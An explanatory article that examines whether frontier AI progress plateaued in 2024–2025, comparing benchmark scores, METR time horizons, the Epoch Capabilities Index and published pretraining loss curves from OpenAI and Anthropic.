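# Has frontier AI progress plateaued? Benchmark trends from 2024 to 2025 and the sigmoid reading of them

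## What would a plateau in AI progress look like?

A plateau in AI progress is a period in which the abilities of the best AI models stop improving or improve much more slowly than before. In 2024 and 2025, many observers said a plateau had begun, and some researchers fitted S-shaped curves to test results and concluded that progress had passed its fastest point. Others saw steady or even accelerating progress in much the same results. The two camps disagreed partly about the facts, but they also meant different things by "plateau" and measured progress on different scales.

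Frontier models are the most capable models available at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but was no longer one when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, traces the frontier over time by keeping only the models that advanced the state of the art at release.

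Developers build these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. For several years, developers improved models mainly by expanding this stage, with more data and larger models. Then in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model gets further training, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success), and learns to work through a problem at length before answering. The two kinds of model are not completely distinct. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that developers also began, within the same few months, to use more computing power on each answer.

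Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified has problems from real open-source software projects, and automatic tests check the model's fixes. Once the best models all score near the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years.

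### Three meanings of "plateau"

Someone who says that progress has plateaued may mean that capability has stopped rising, that it is rising by a smaller percentage each year, or that each new model adds a smaller absolute gain than its predecessor did. One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose, for example, that some measure of ability stands at 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 110 at yearly intervals.

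| Step | Absolute gain | Percentage growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 20 to 40 | 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 40 to 80 | 40 | 100% | 1 |
| 80 to 110 | 30 | 37.5% | 0.46 |

On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the line climbs by the same height three times and then by less than half that height, which looks like a clear slowdown. On an ordinary axis, the last step is the second largest in the series. If the final value had been 130, the absolute gain would have been 50, the largest yet, even though percentage growth would still have dropped from 100% to 62.5%. The measure is still rising with either final value.

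The gain per model also depends on how often companies choose to release. If the developers in this example had released four models in the last year, evenly spaced in ability, each would have added only 7.5, and a customer comparing each with the one before might well have thought progress was slowing, even though the yearly gain was still 30. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is if an analyst counts each one as a separate data point. For this reason, Epoch AI fills in the values between releases day by day in one version of its trend tests.

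### The logistic curve

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off. The usual formula for one is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here t is time, L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches, r is the growth rate, and t0 is the date of the inflection point. Long before t0, the exponential term is much larger than the 1 added to it, so the curve is almost exactly L × exp(r(t − t0)), an exponential with a doubling time of about 0.69/r. At t0 the exponential term equals 1, so the curve is at half its ceiling. It is also rising at its fastest, by rL/4 per unit of time. After t0, the curve gains less in each successive unit of time. The table below gives values for a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and a growth rate of 1 per year.

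| Years from inflection point | Value | Gain over the year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | | |
| −3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 164% |
| −2 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 151% |
| −1 | 26.9 | 15.0 | 126% |
| 0 | 50.0 | 23.1 | 86% |
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 46% |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 8% |
| 4 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 3% |

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. It equals r(1 − f/L), where f is the current value and L is the ceiling, so it begins near r, drops to r/2 at the inflection point, and then approaches zero. Absolute gains keep increasing until the inflection point, and the value itself never stops rising. Two people could therefore date the slowdown on the same curve years apart, depending on which quantity they mean.

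The early part of a sigmoid is hard to forecast from because it looks much like an exponential. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when only this part is available, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### A sigmoid in the score and a sigmoid in ability

Benchmark scores follow sigmoids for a reason that has nothing to do with limits on AI. A score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a benchmark that starts out too hard for every model and ends up too easy for the best ones must trace something like an S. Ho and colleagues build this into a formula:

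score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its inflection point at zero. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

If frontier models gained exactly one unit of capability every year indefinitely, and all of them took a test with a slope of 1, their scores would match the "Value" column of the table above, read as percentages. A year's progress would add 23 points in the middle of the period but only 3 by the end, even though the models improved by the same amount each year. Scores near the top of a test can therefore look almost equally flat whether progress is steady or has stalled.

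The curve's lower and upper limits need not be 0% and 100%. Blind guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and Ho and colleagues note that faulty questions can keep even an excellent model from scoring 100%. How soon the curve flattens depends on the test's design. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares two ways of writing a thousand questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test can detect small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widens that range but makes the results noisier, because there are few questions at each level. A test with a narrow range has a steep curve, and Epoch AI observes that a steep curve suggests the benchmark will saturate quickly.

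A scoring rule can force a test score to level off, but it can't force ability to do so, so the claim that ability is following a sigmoid needs evidence beyond flattening scores. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, which have no fixed maximum, and places the inflection point on 6 June 2025. The paper presents this curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast. Judging whether ability is levelling off, which is the claim in dispute, requires some knowledge of how researchers measure ability without a ceiling. The two most important measures are METR's 50% time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

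### The 50% time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They first measured how long tasks take people. Their 170 tasks included 66 single-step software tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks of between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 eight-hour machine learning research problems. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run many times faster.

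Professionals who averaged about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, though for 21 tasks the researchers estimated the length themselves. AI models then tried the same tasks, about eight times each, with software that let them use tools. The researchers scored each attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task allowed partial credit, they set the pass mark at a human level of performance.

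For each model they then fitted a curve to the chance of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β controls how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The fit also yields the horizon, h. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, and σ of zero is one half. The formula uses the logarithm of task length because success drops by similar amounts each time the length is multiplied by the same factor, rather than each time a minute is added.

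A model with a 50% horizon, h, of 60 minutes and β equal to 1 has a predicted success rate of 67% on half-hour tasks and 33% on two-hour ones. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 15 minutes for this model. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of actual models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Their estimates of the 50% horizon ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

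A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually needs less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

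The trend in time horizons deserves more trust than the exact number of minutes. The minutes depend heavily on whose work is timed. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software issues as the people who maintained the code. But if every timing were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly good news for the question of a plateau, which depends much more on the shape of the curve than on its height. However, ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling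 time could also be off if stronger people worked on the harder tasks, which has not been tested.

The horizon has no maximum in principle, but in practice METR needs tasks long enough to make the strongest models fail. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), mentions the difficulty of measurement in its full title.

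### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans, so its method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. An item response model instead estimates difficulty from the test results. Psychologists developed these models to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. A raw exam mark mixes the two. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* gives the example of students whose marks depend on which questions happened to come up. An item response model gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers. Many versions also give each question a slope, which describes how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones.

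Chess ratings work in much the same way. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings determines the chance that one beats the other. An item response model treats the question as the opponent.

Epoch AI applies this idea to whole benchmarks, using the formula of Ho and colleagues given above, and can therefore compare two models even if they have not taken the same tests. Suppose that an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a medium one, and that both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The formula puts the old model one unit above the easy benchmark and two units below the medium one, so the medium benchmark is three units harder. A new model, never tested on the easy benchmark, scores 73% on the medium one. It is therefore one unit above the medium benchmark and three units above the old model. Its expected score on the easy benchmark would be 98%, which is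 a poor guide to how far ahead it is.

Real data has many more links, and they are noisier. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, roughly a fifth of the possible pairings, and used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to place the benchmarks on a common scale. The calculation uses no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores. Epoch AI says the current index combines 41 benchmarks.

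The formula uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. In the paper, zero is the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. GPT-5 is thus 46% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first scale and 15% above it on the second, but neither percentage is meaningful, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The index therefore cannot show that the percentage growth of capability has fallen, but it can show whether the frontier is still rising and whether it gains fewer points per year than before. Percentages do make sense for the time horizon, because it has a true zero.

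A single number also leaves out how a model's performance varies between kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into separate scales, including one for scientific knowledge and one for agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps.

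*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the deeper objection that the spacing between models comes from the choice of the logistic function, and that other S-shaped functions can fit the benchmark data just as well. On this view, the index ranks models reasonably well, but a rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. The paper grants that a different function would leave the chart's overall shape much the same. A more serious worry is that people keep writing new benchmarks to suit current models, which could distort the scale over time. If so, a modest change in the index's slope is weaker evidence of a slowdown or speed-up than it looks.

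The same essay describes the index and the time horizon as essentially one picture with different vertical axes, and the data support this fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures across models and found a strong relationship (R² = 0.85), with the horizon in minutes close to exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability on the index. Each equal addition to capability multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in task length can describe the same progress. If the series 10, 20, 40, 80, 110 were yearly horizons in minutes, each doubling would add about 0.19 units of capability and the final step only 0.09. Capability would grow at less than half its former pace in the final year, even though the horizon grew by 30 minutes, as much as in the first two years combined.

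## Why did many observers conclude in 2024 and 2025 that progress was slowing?

When the claim of a slowdown first spread widely, in November 2024, neither the time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index existed, so observers relied on press reports, on what companies had and had not released, and on their own experience with chatbots. Many also expected a slowdown because earlier gains had come from making models larger, and developers seemed to be running short of the data and computing power to continue.

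### The press reports of November 2024

AI companies had good reason to invest in scale. In 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu showed that more data and computing power improved machine learning systems by predictable amounts. OpenAI noticed the same trend and in 2020 coined the term "scaling laws" for it. As Booth recounts in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (2024), companies then bet hundreds of millions on larger computing clusters and datasets.

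In November 2024, The Information reported that an unreleased OpenAI model called Orion had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, raising doubts at the company about further progress. Days later, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that several leading developers were getting diminishing returns from scaling. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said much the same. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once an ardent believer in scaling, said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Gary Marcus, an author and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." He had been warning of a wall in AI progress since 2022.

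The companies' release records partly supported these reports. Anthropic had updated its medium-sized model, Sonnet, until it was more capable than the largest one, Opus. The company had promised a new Opus by the end of the year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would no longer give a date. Google had updated Gemini Pro but not the larger Gemini Ultra. OpenAI's newest model, o1-preview, scored higher than GPT-4o on some benchmarks and lower on others.

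Amodei replied that at every stage so far people had found reasons why scaling must end, most recently a shortage of data, poor data and models' inability to reason. He had seen such predictions fail so often that he thought scaling would probably continue. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote "there is no wall" on X in reply to Marcus.

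After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thought that they had simply expected too much, such as a model that could already write a PhD thesis. He also pointed out that GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3, and only 19 months had passed since GPT-4's release, so the next big jump was not yet late on that schedule.

Almost everyone quoted had something at stake. Amodei said that Anthropic would have "failed deeply as a company" if it could not produce more powerful models. Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, had less money and computing power than its rivals, so it stood to gain if size mattered less. The public also had no measurements to check these claims. Whether a model disappointed its makers depended as much on their expectations as on its performance.

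A month later, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 75.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, up from GPT-4o's 5%. Talk of a wall continued because o3 was a reasoning model and the November reports had been about pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described growing evidence that pretraining might be hitting a wall and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. He was writing about the implications for law, since governments had largely assumed that more advanced AI would mean larger pretrained models.

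### The reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. It was larger than GPT-4o and far more expensive to use. Altman warned at the launch that it was not a reasoning model and would not crush benchmarks. OpenAI's biggest model was therefore not its best, and to people who had followed the November reports, this looked like confirmation of a slowdown.

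According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team that built GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression, reasoning that a model that predicts unseen text well must have found structure in it. They therefore trusted measures of prediction more than benchmarks, and believed that small improvements in prediction could bring large changes in behaviour. Outsiders could not see the prediction measures at the time.

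Expectations for GPT-5 were higher still. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Two weeks after its release in August, Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, found it "just fine". His *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) described a model slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming", and more than 4,000 users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o.

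Newport argued more broadly that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because OpenAI had pretrained larger models on more text. He wrote that some time after GPT-4, companies found that this no longer worked as well, and from autumn 2024 they turned to refining models they had already pretrained. He compared pretraining to building a car and the later training to tuning it. Tuning could raise scores on particular benchmarks, but he did not expect it to bring the broad leaps of earlier years. Marcus told him that although the 2025 models scored better than those of 2024, few companies seemed to find them much more useful.

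People remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and were disappointed by GPT-5, partly because it came out only four months after o3, so regular users saw a small improvement. Someone who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have noticed a much larger one.

People were also judging different models. One academic commented under Newport's post that ChatGPT was terrible at specialist work, and later explained that their employer allowed only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, neither of which is a reasoning model. The academic then tried GPT-5's reasoning mode on a work problem. The answer was possibly better but still confidently wrong, with invented references. Another commenter reported large productivity gains from o3. These anecdotes show why experiences differed so much, but they cannot establish a trend.

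### Why pretraining might run into limits

The causal argument is stronger than the anecdotes, and it starts from the scaling laws themselves. These relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the resources used in training. In OpenAI's 2020 work on language models, the relation for computing power was roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computation. If the loss starts at 1, ten times as much computation brings it down to 0.89, a hundred times as much to 0.79, and a thousand times as much to 0.71. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and gains slightly less. Larger models also need more text, so the demand for data grows too.

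Steady progress by this route therefore needs exponentially growing resources. Sevilla estimated in 2024 that GPT-4 had taken about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and that another step of that size would need up to a million of the specialized chips called GPUs. The largest known cluster, Elon Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000. Data might run out even sooner. Marcus suggested that there was no longer enough fresh text, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said that high-quality data was especially scarce for reasoning and mathematics. If companies can no longer multiply their resources, the loss falls more slowly, and capability should level off if it depends on the loss.

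This helps explain how the two sides in November 2024 could both cite the scaling laws. An investor who compares spending with results will see diminishing returns even if every model performs as the laws predict. Anthropic's statement that it had seen no deviation from the laws is compatible with that complaint. Marcus made a stronger claim, that the new models had performed worse than the laws predicted. Much of the press coverage did not separate these two claims. A third possibility was that models were predicting text as well as expected but were less useful than people had hoped.

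The argument also assumes that developers cannot find ways to get a lower loss from the same resources. Erdil expected each tenfold increase in scale to require new innovations, but he did not think this meant slower progress overall. The argument further assumes that no different kind of training can take over, which OpenAI challenged in April 2025. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that reinforcement learning followed the same trend, with performance improving as computation increased, and that OpenAI had increased the computation for both this training and the model's reasoning by another factor of ten.

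Reinforcement learning may also reach its own limits, since repeated tenfold increases become expensive there too. Ge and colleagues later modeled a version of this account as a curve with separate waves for base models and reasoning.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic revealed in 2026

Outsiders could not check whether pretraining had stalled until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use this measure to agree on shared safety standards, and that the urgency of doing so outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan disagreed with Pachocki about how to use the measure,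 but both companies' figures went back to the models in dispute.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A researcher gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that probability is 40%, the loss on that word is 0.92, the negative natural logarithm of 0.4. The model's loss on a text, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the text's tokens, which are the words and word fragments that models work with. A lower loss is better, and a model that assigned 100% probability to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

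OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 figures below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The others are from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability scores use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

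| OpenAI model | Release | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 | |

Next-token prediction loss barely changed between GPT-4 and o3, apart from GPT-4.5. GPT-4 and o3 both gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, while GPT-6.2 Astra gives it about 47%. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) extends this flat period to GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

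Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic's record shows a similar but less pronounced pattern. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the loss levels in the two tables are not comparable.

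| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

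Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then stayed the same for three successive Sonnet models. According to 机器之心, it fell by only slightly more than 0.012 from mid-2024 to mid-2025. From April to November 2026, counting the internal model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year. So Anthropic's pretraining gains slowed to roughly half their earlier pace and later exceeded it.

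The critics of 2024 were therefore right that pretraining was improving models more slowly than before at both companies, though they could not observe this directly. Raschka says he had maintained all along that pretraining was boring but not plateauing. The figures for 2026 support him, as does GPT-4.5, whose lower loss shows that a larger model could still improve. His claim fits the models that OpenAI sold in 2024 and 2025 much less well.

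Critics were wrong to think this slowdown marked a limit. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation for OpenAI's sudden improvement. According to gw, it was widely known that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and had plenty of unused computing power. Because a company can catch up only once, this explanation is also a reason not to project the rapid fall of 2026 very far ahead.

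### How reliable are the loss figures?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artifact of measurement. OpenAI trained its recent models on more code, so they might do unusually well on a test made of code without having improved as much elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but does not rule it out.

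Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on the first point. He measured the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all published after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three datasets correlated strongly, which makes a purely code-related improvement less likely, though the 19 models included none from OpenAI.

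The start of the flat stretch may also be misleading, because GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison could hide some improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The difference in tokens would not affect comparisons between GPT-4o and later models that divide text the same way.

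The published charts also don't test the scaling laws, because they show loss by date, while the laws relate loss to computation and data. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against the computation used to train them. Without such a plot, nobody outside the companies can tell whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the laws or only of people's expectations.

### Similar loss, very different ability

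GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but capability scores of 127 and 149. The losses are close because OpenAI makes its reasoning models by further training an existing base model, as AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains, and its base models at the time included GPT-4o. The company reportedly called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning" internally. Pretraining loss describes only the base model. Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, and writing out a chain of reasoning before answering does not lower it either.

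Reinforcement learning changes how well a model uses what it has learned. A model that has learned to try an approach, check the result and start again if needed can solve more problems without being any better at predicting a page of someone else's code.

GPT-4.5's larger base model lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the capability score by 10 points compared with GPT-4o. Reasoning training and more computation for each answer raised the score by 22 points, about twice as much, with hardly any change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of that 22-point gain to reinforcement learning.

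The same thing happened at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5 in eight months. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss suggests a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum. Kaplan had a reason to emphasize this, because he was arguing against a limit on AI development based on loss alone. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Despite Kaplan's motive, the losses in his main example are OpenAI's own.

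Capability gains did not speed up as much as the fall in pretraining loss did in 2026. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, when its pretraining loss was flat, and by 27 points in the following 19 months, which include the steep fall in loss. 机器之心 reports that METR's analysts also found that loss began to fall about 4 to 10 times as fast in early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two pairs of models are a small sample, but predicting capability directly from loss would have failed in both periods.

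Pretraining nevertheless matters a good deal. Ivanov estimated how much models improve when their base models do not. Among his 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best downloadable models as a group. Ivanov is unsure whether this ratio holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, and the other methods kept working, capability would still rise after a complete halt in pretraining progress, but at about half the overall pace, which would be a serious slowdown.

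Pretraining slowed, almost to a standstill in OpenAI's main models, and then recovered, but overall capability kept rising throughout. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models.

This evidence weakens Newport's forecast more than it weakens his worry that the gains were narrow. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and benchmarks tend to favour the same subjects. A capability index built from benchmarks may therefore overstate how much models improved at everything else.

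### Is scaling running out in 2026?

Some experts still argue that scaling is running into limits. In November 2026, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its latest expert panel assessment, which it commissions every five years. According to the summary by Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that new, high-quality data is running short and that computation for frontier models has become too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

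The panel's description of where gains will come from fits the evidence fairly well, and some of the change has already happened. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run. Developers have thus found ways to lower the loss without the enormous training runs that were considered unavoidable in the pretraining argument.

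Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A shortage could therefore slow progress both by slowing research and by limiting the size of any one model.

The panel's warning is harder to reconcile with the loss curves if it means that pretraining itself is nearly exhausted. OpenAI's figures, published 12 days after the AI100 assessment, show the fastest fall in loss since at least 2022. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities from models with a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, and OpenAI's unreleased model is already at 0.732.

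## What did benchmark scores do from 2024 to 2025?

In November 2024 only insiders could see the loss curves, but anyone could look up benchmark scores. Those scores rose quickly in both 2024 and 2025. Scores on some older tests were soon within a few points of the maximum, while scores on newer, harder tests started near zero and kept rising into 2026. The seven benchmarks below were among the most cited.

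| Benchmark | Introduced | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from the humanities to the sciences |
| MATH | 2021 | Competition-level mathematics problems |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | Graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2023 (original SWE-bench) | Fixing problems in real software projects |
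| FrontierMath | 2024 | Unpublished mathematics problems, from undergraduate level up to research level (Tier 4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2025 | Expert-written questions in dozens of academic subjects, some with images |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Grid puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few examples |

The next table gives a leading score at each of four dates, or the nearest date with a usable figure. A dash means the test did not exist yet or had no comparable score for that date.

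| Benchmark | Start of 2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4, 86.4% | o1-preview, 92.3% | o3, 93% | – |
| MATH | GPT-4o, 60.3% (May) | o1, 94.8% | o3-mini, 97.9% (January) | – |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4, 38.8% | o3, 87.7% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 93.2% | Gemini 4, 96.4% (October) |
| SWE-bench Verified | best model of 2023, 4.4% | o3, 71.7% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% (February) |
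| FrontierMath | – | o3, 25.2% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 31.3% (Tier 4) | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% (Tier 4, corrected version, September) |
| HLE | – | o1, 8.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 38.3% | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% (with tools, September) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | – | o3, 3% (May 2025) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54.2% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 95.8% (November) |

Most scores up to early 2025 come from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Most scores for the end of 2025 come from the next edition, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Both editions assume that companies report their scores accurately. Epoch AI ran the models on GPQA itself, and its results closely matched most developers' figures. OpenAI announced the o3 scores for GPQA, SWE-bench and FrontierMath in December 2024, four months before it released the model.

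### The older tests

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU when it came out in March 2023, leaving at most 13.6 points for later models to gain. o1-preview had reached 92.3% by September 2024, and Epoch AI puts o3 at 93%. Differences this small mean little because, according to Stanford HAI, companies sometimes used unusual prompts to raise their MMLU scores, and academic researchers who repeated the tests got results up to five points different. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options per question, soon neared the maximum too. The best score was 84.0% in early 2025 and 91.2% a year later, when just over four points separated the top 15 models.

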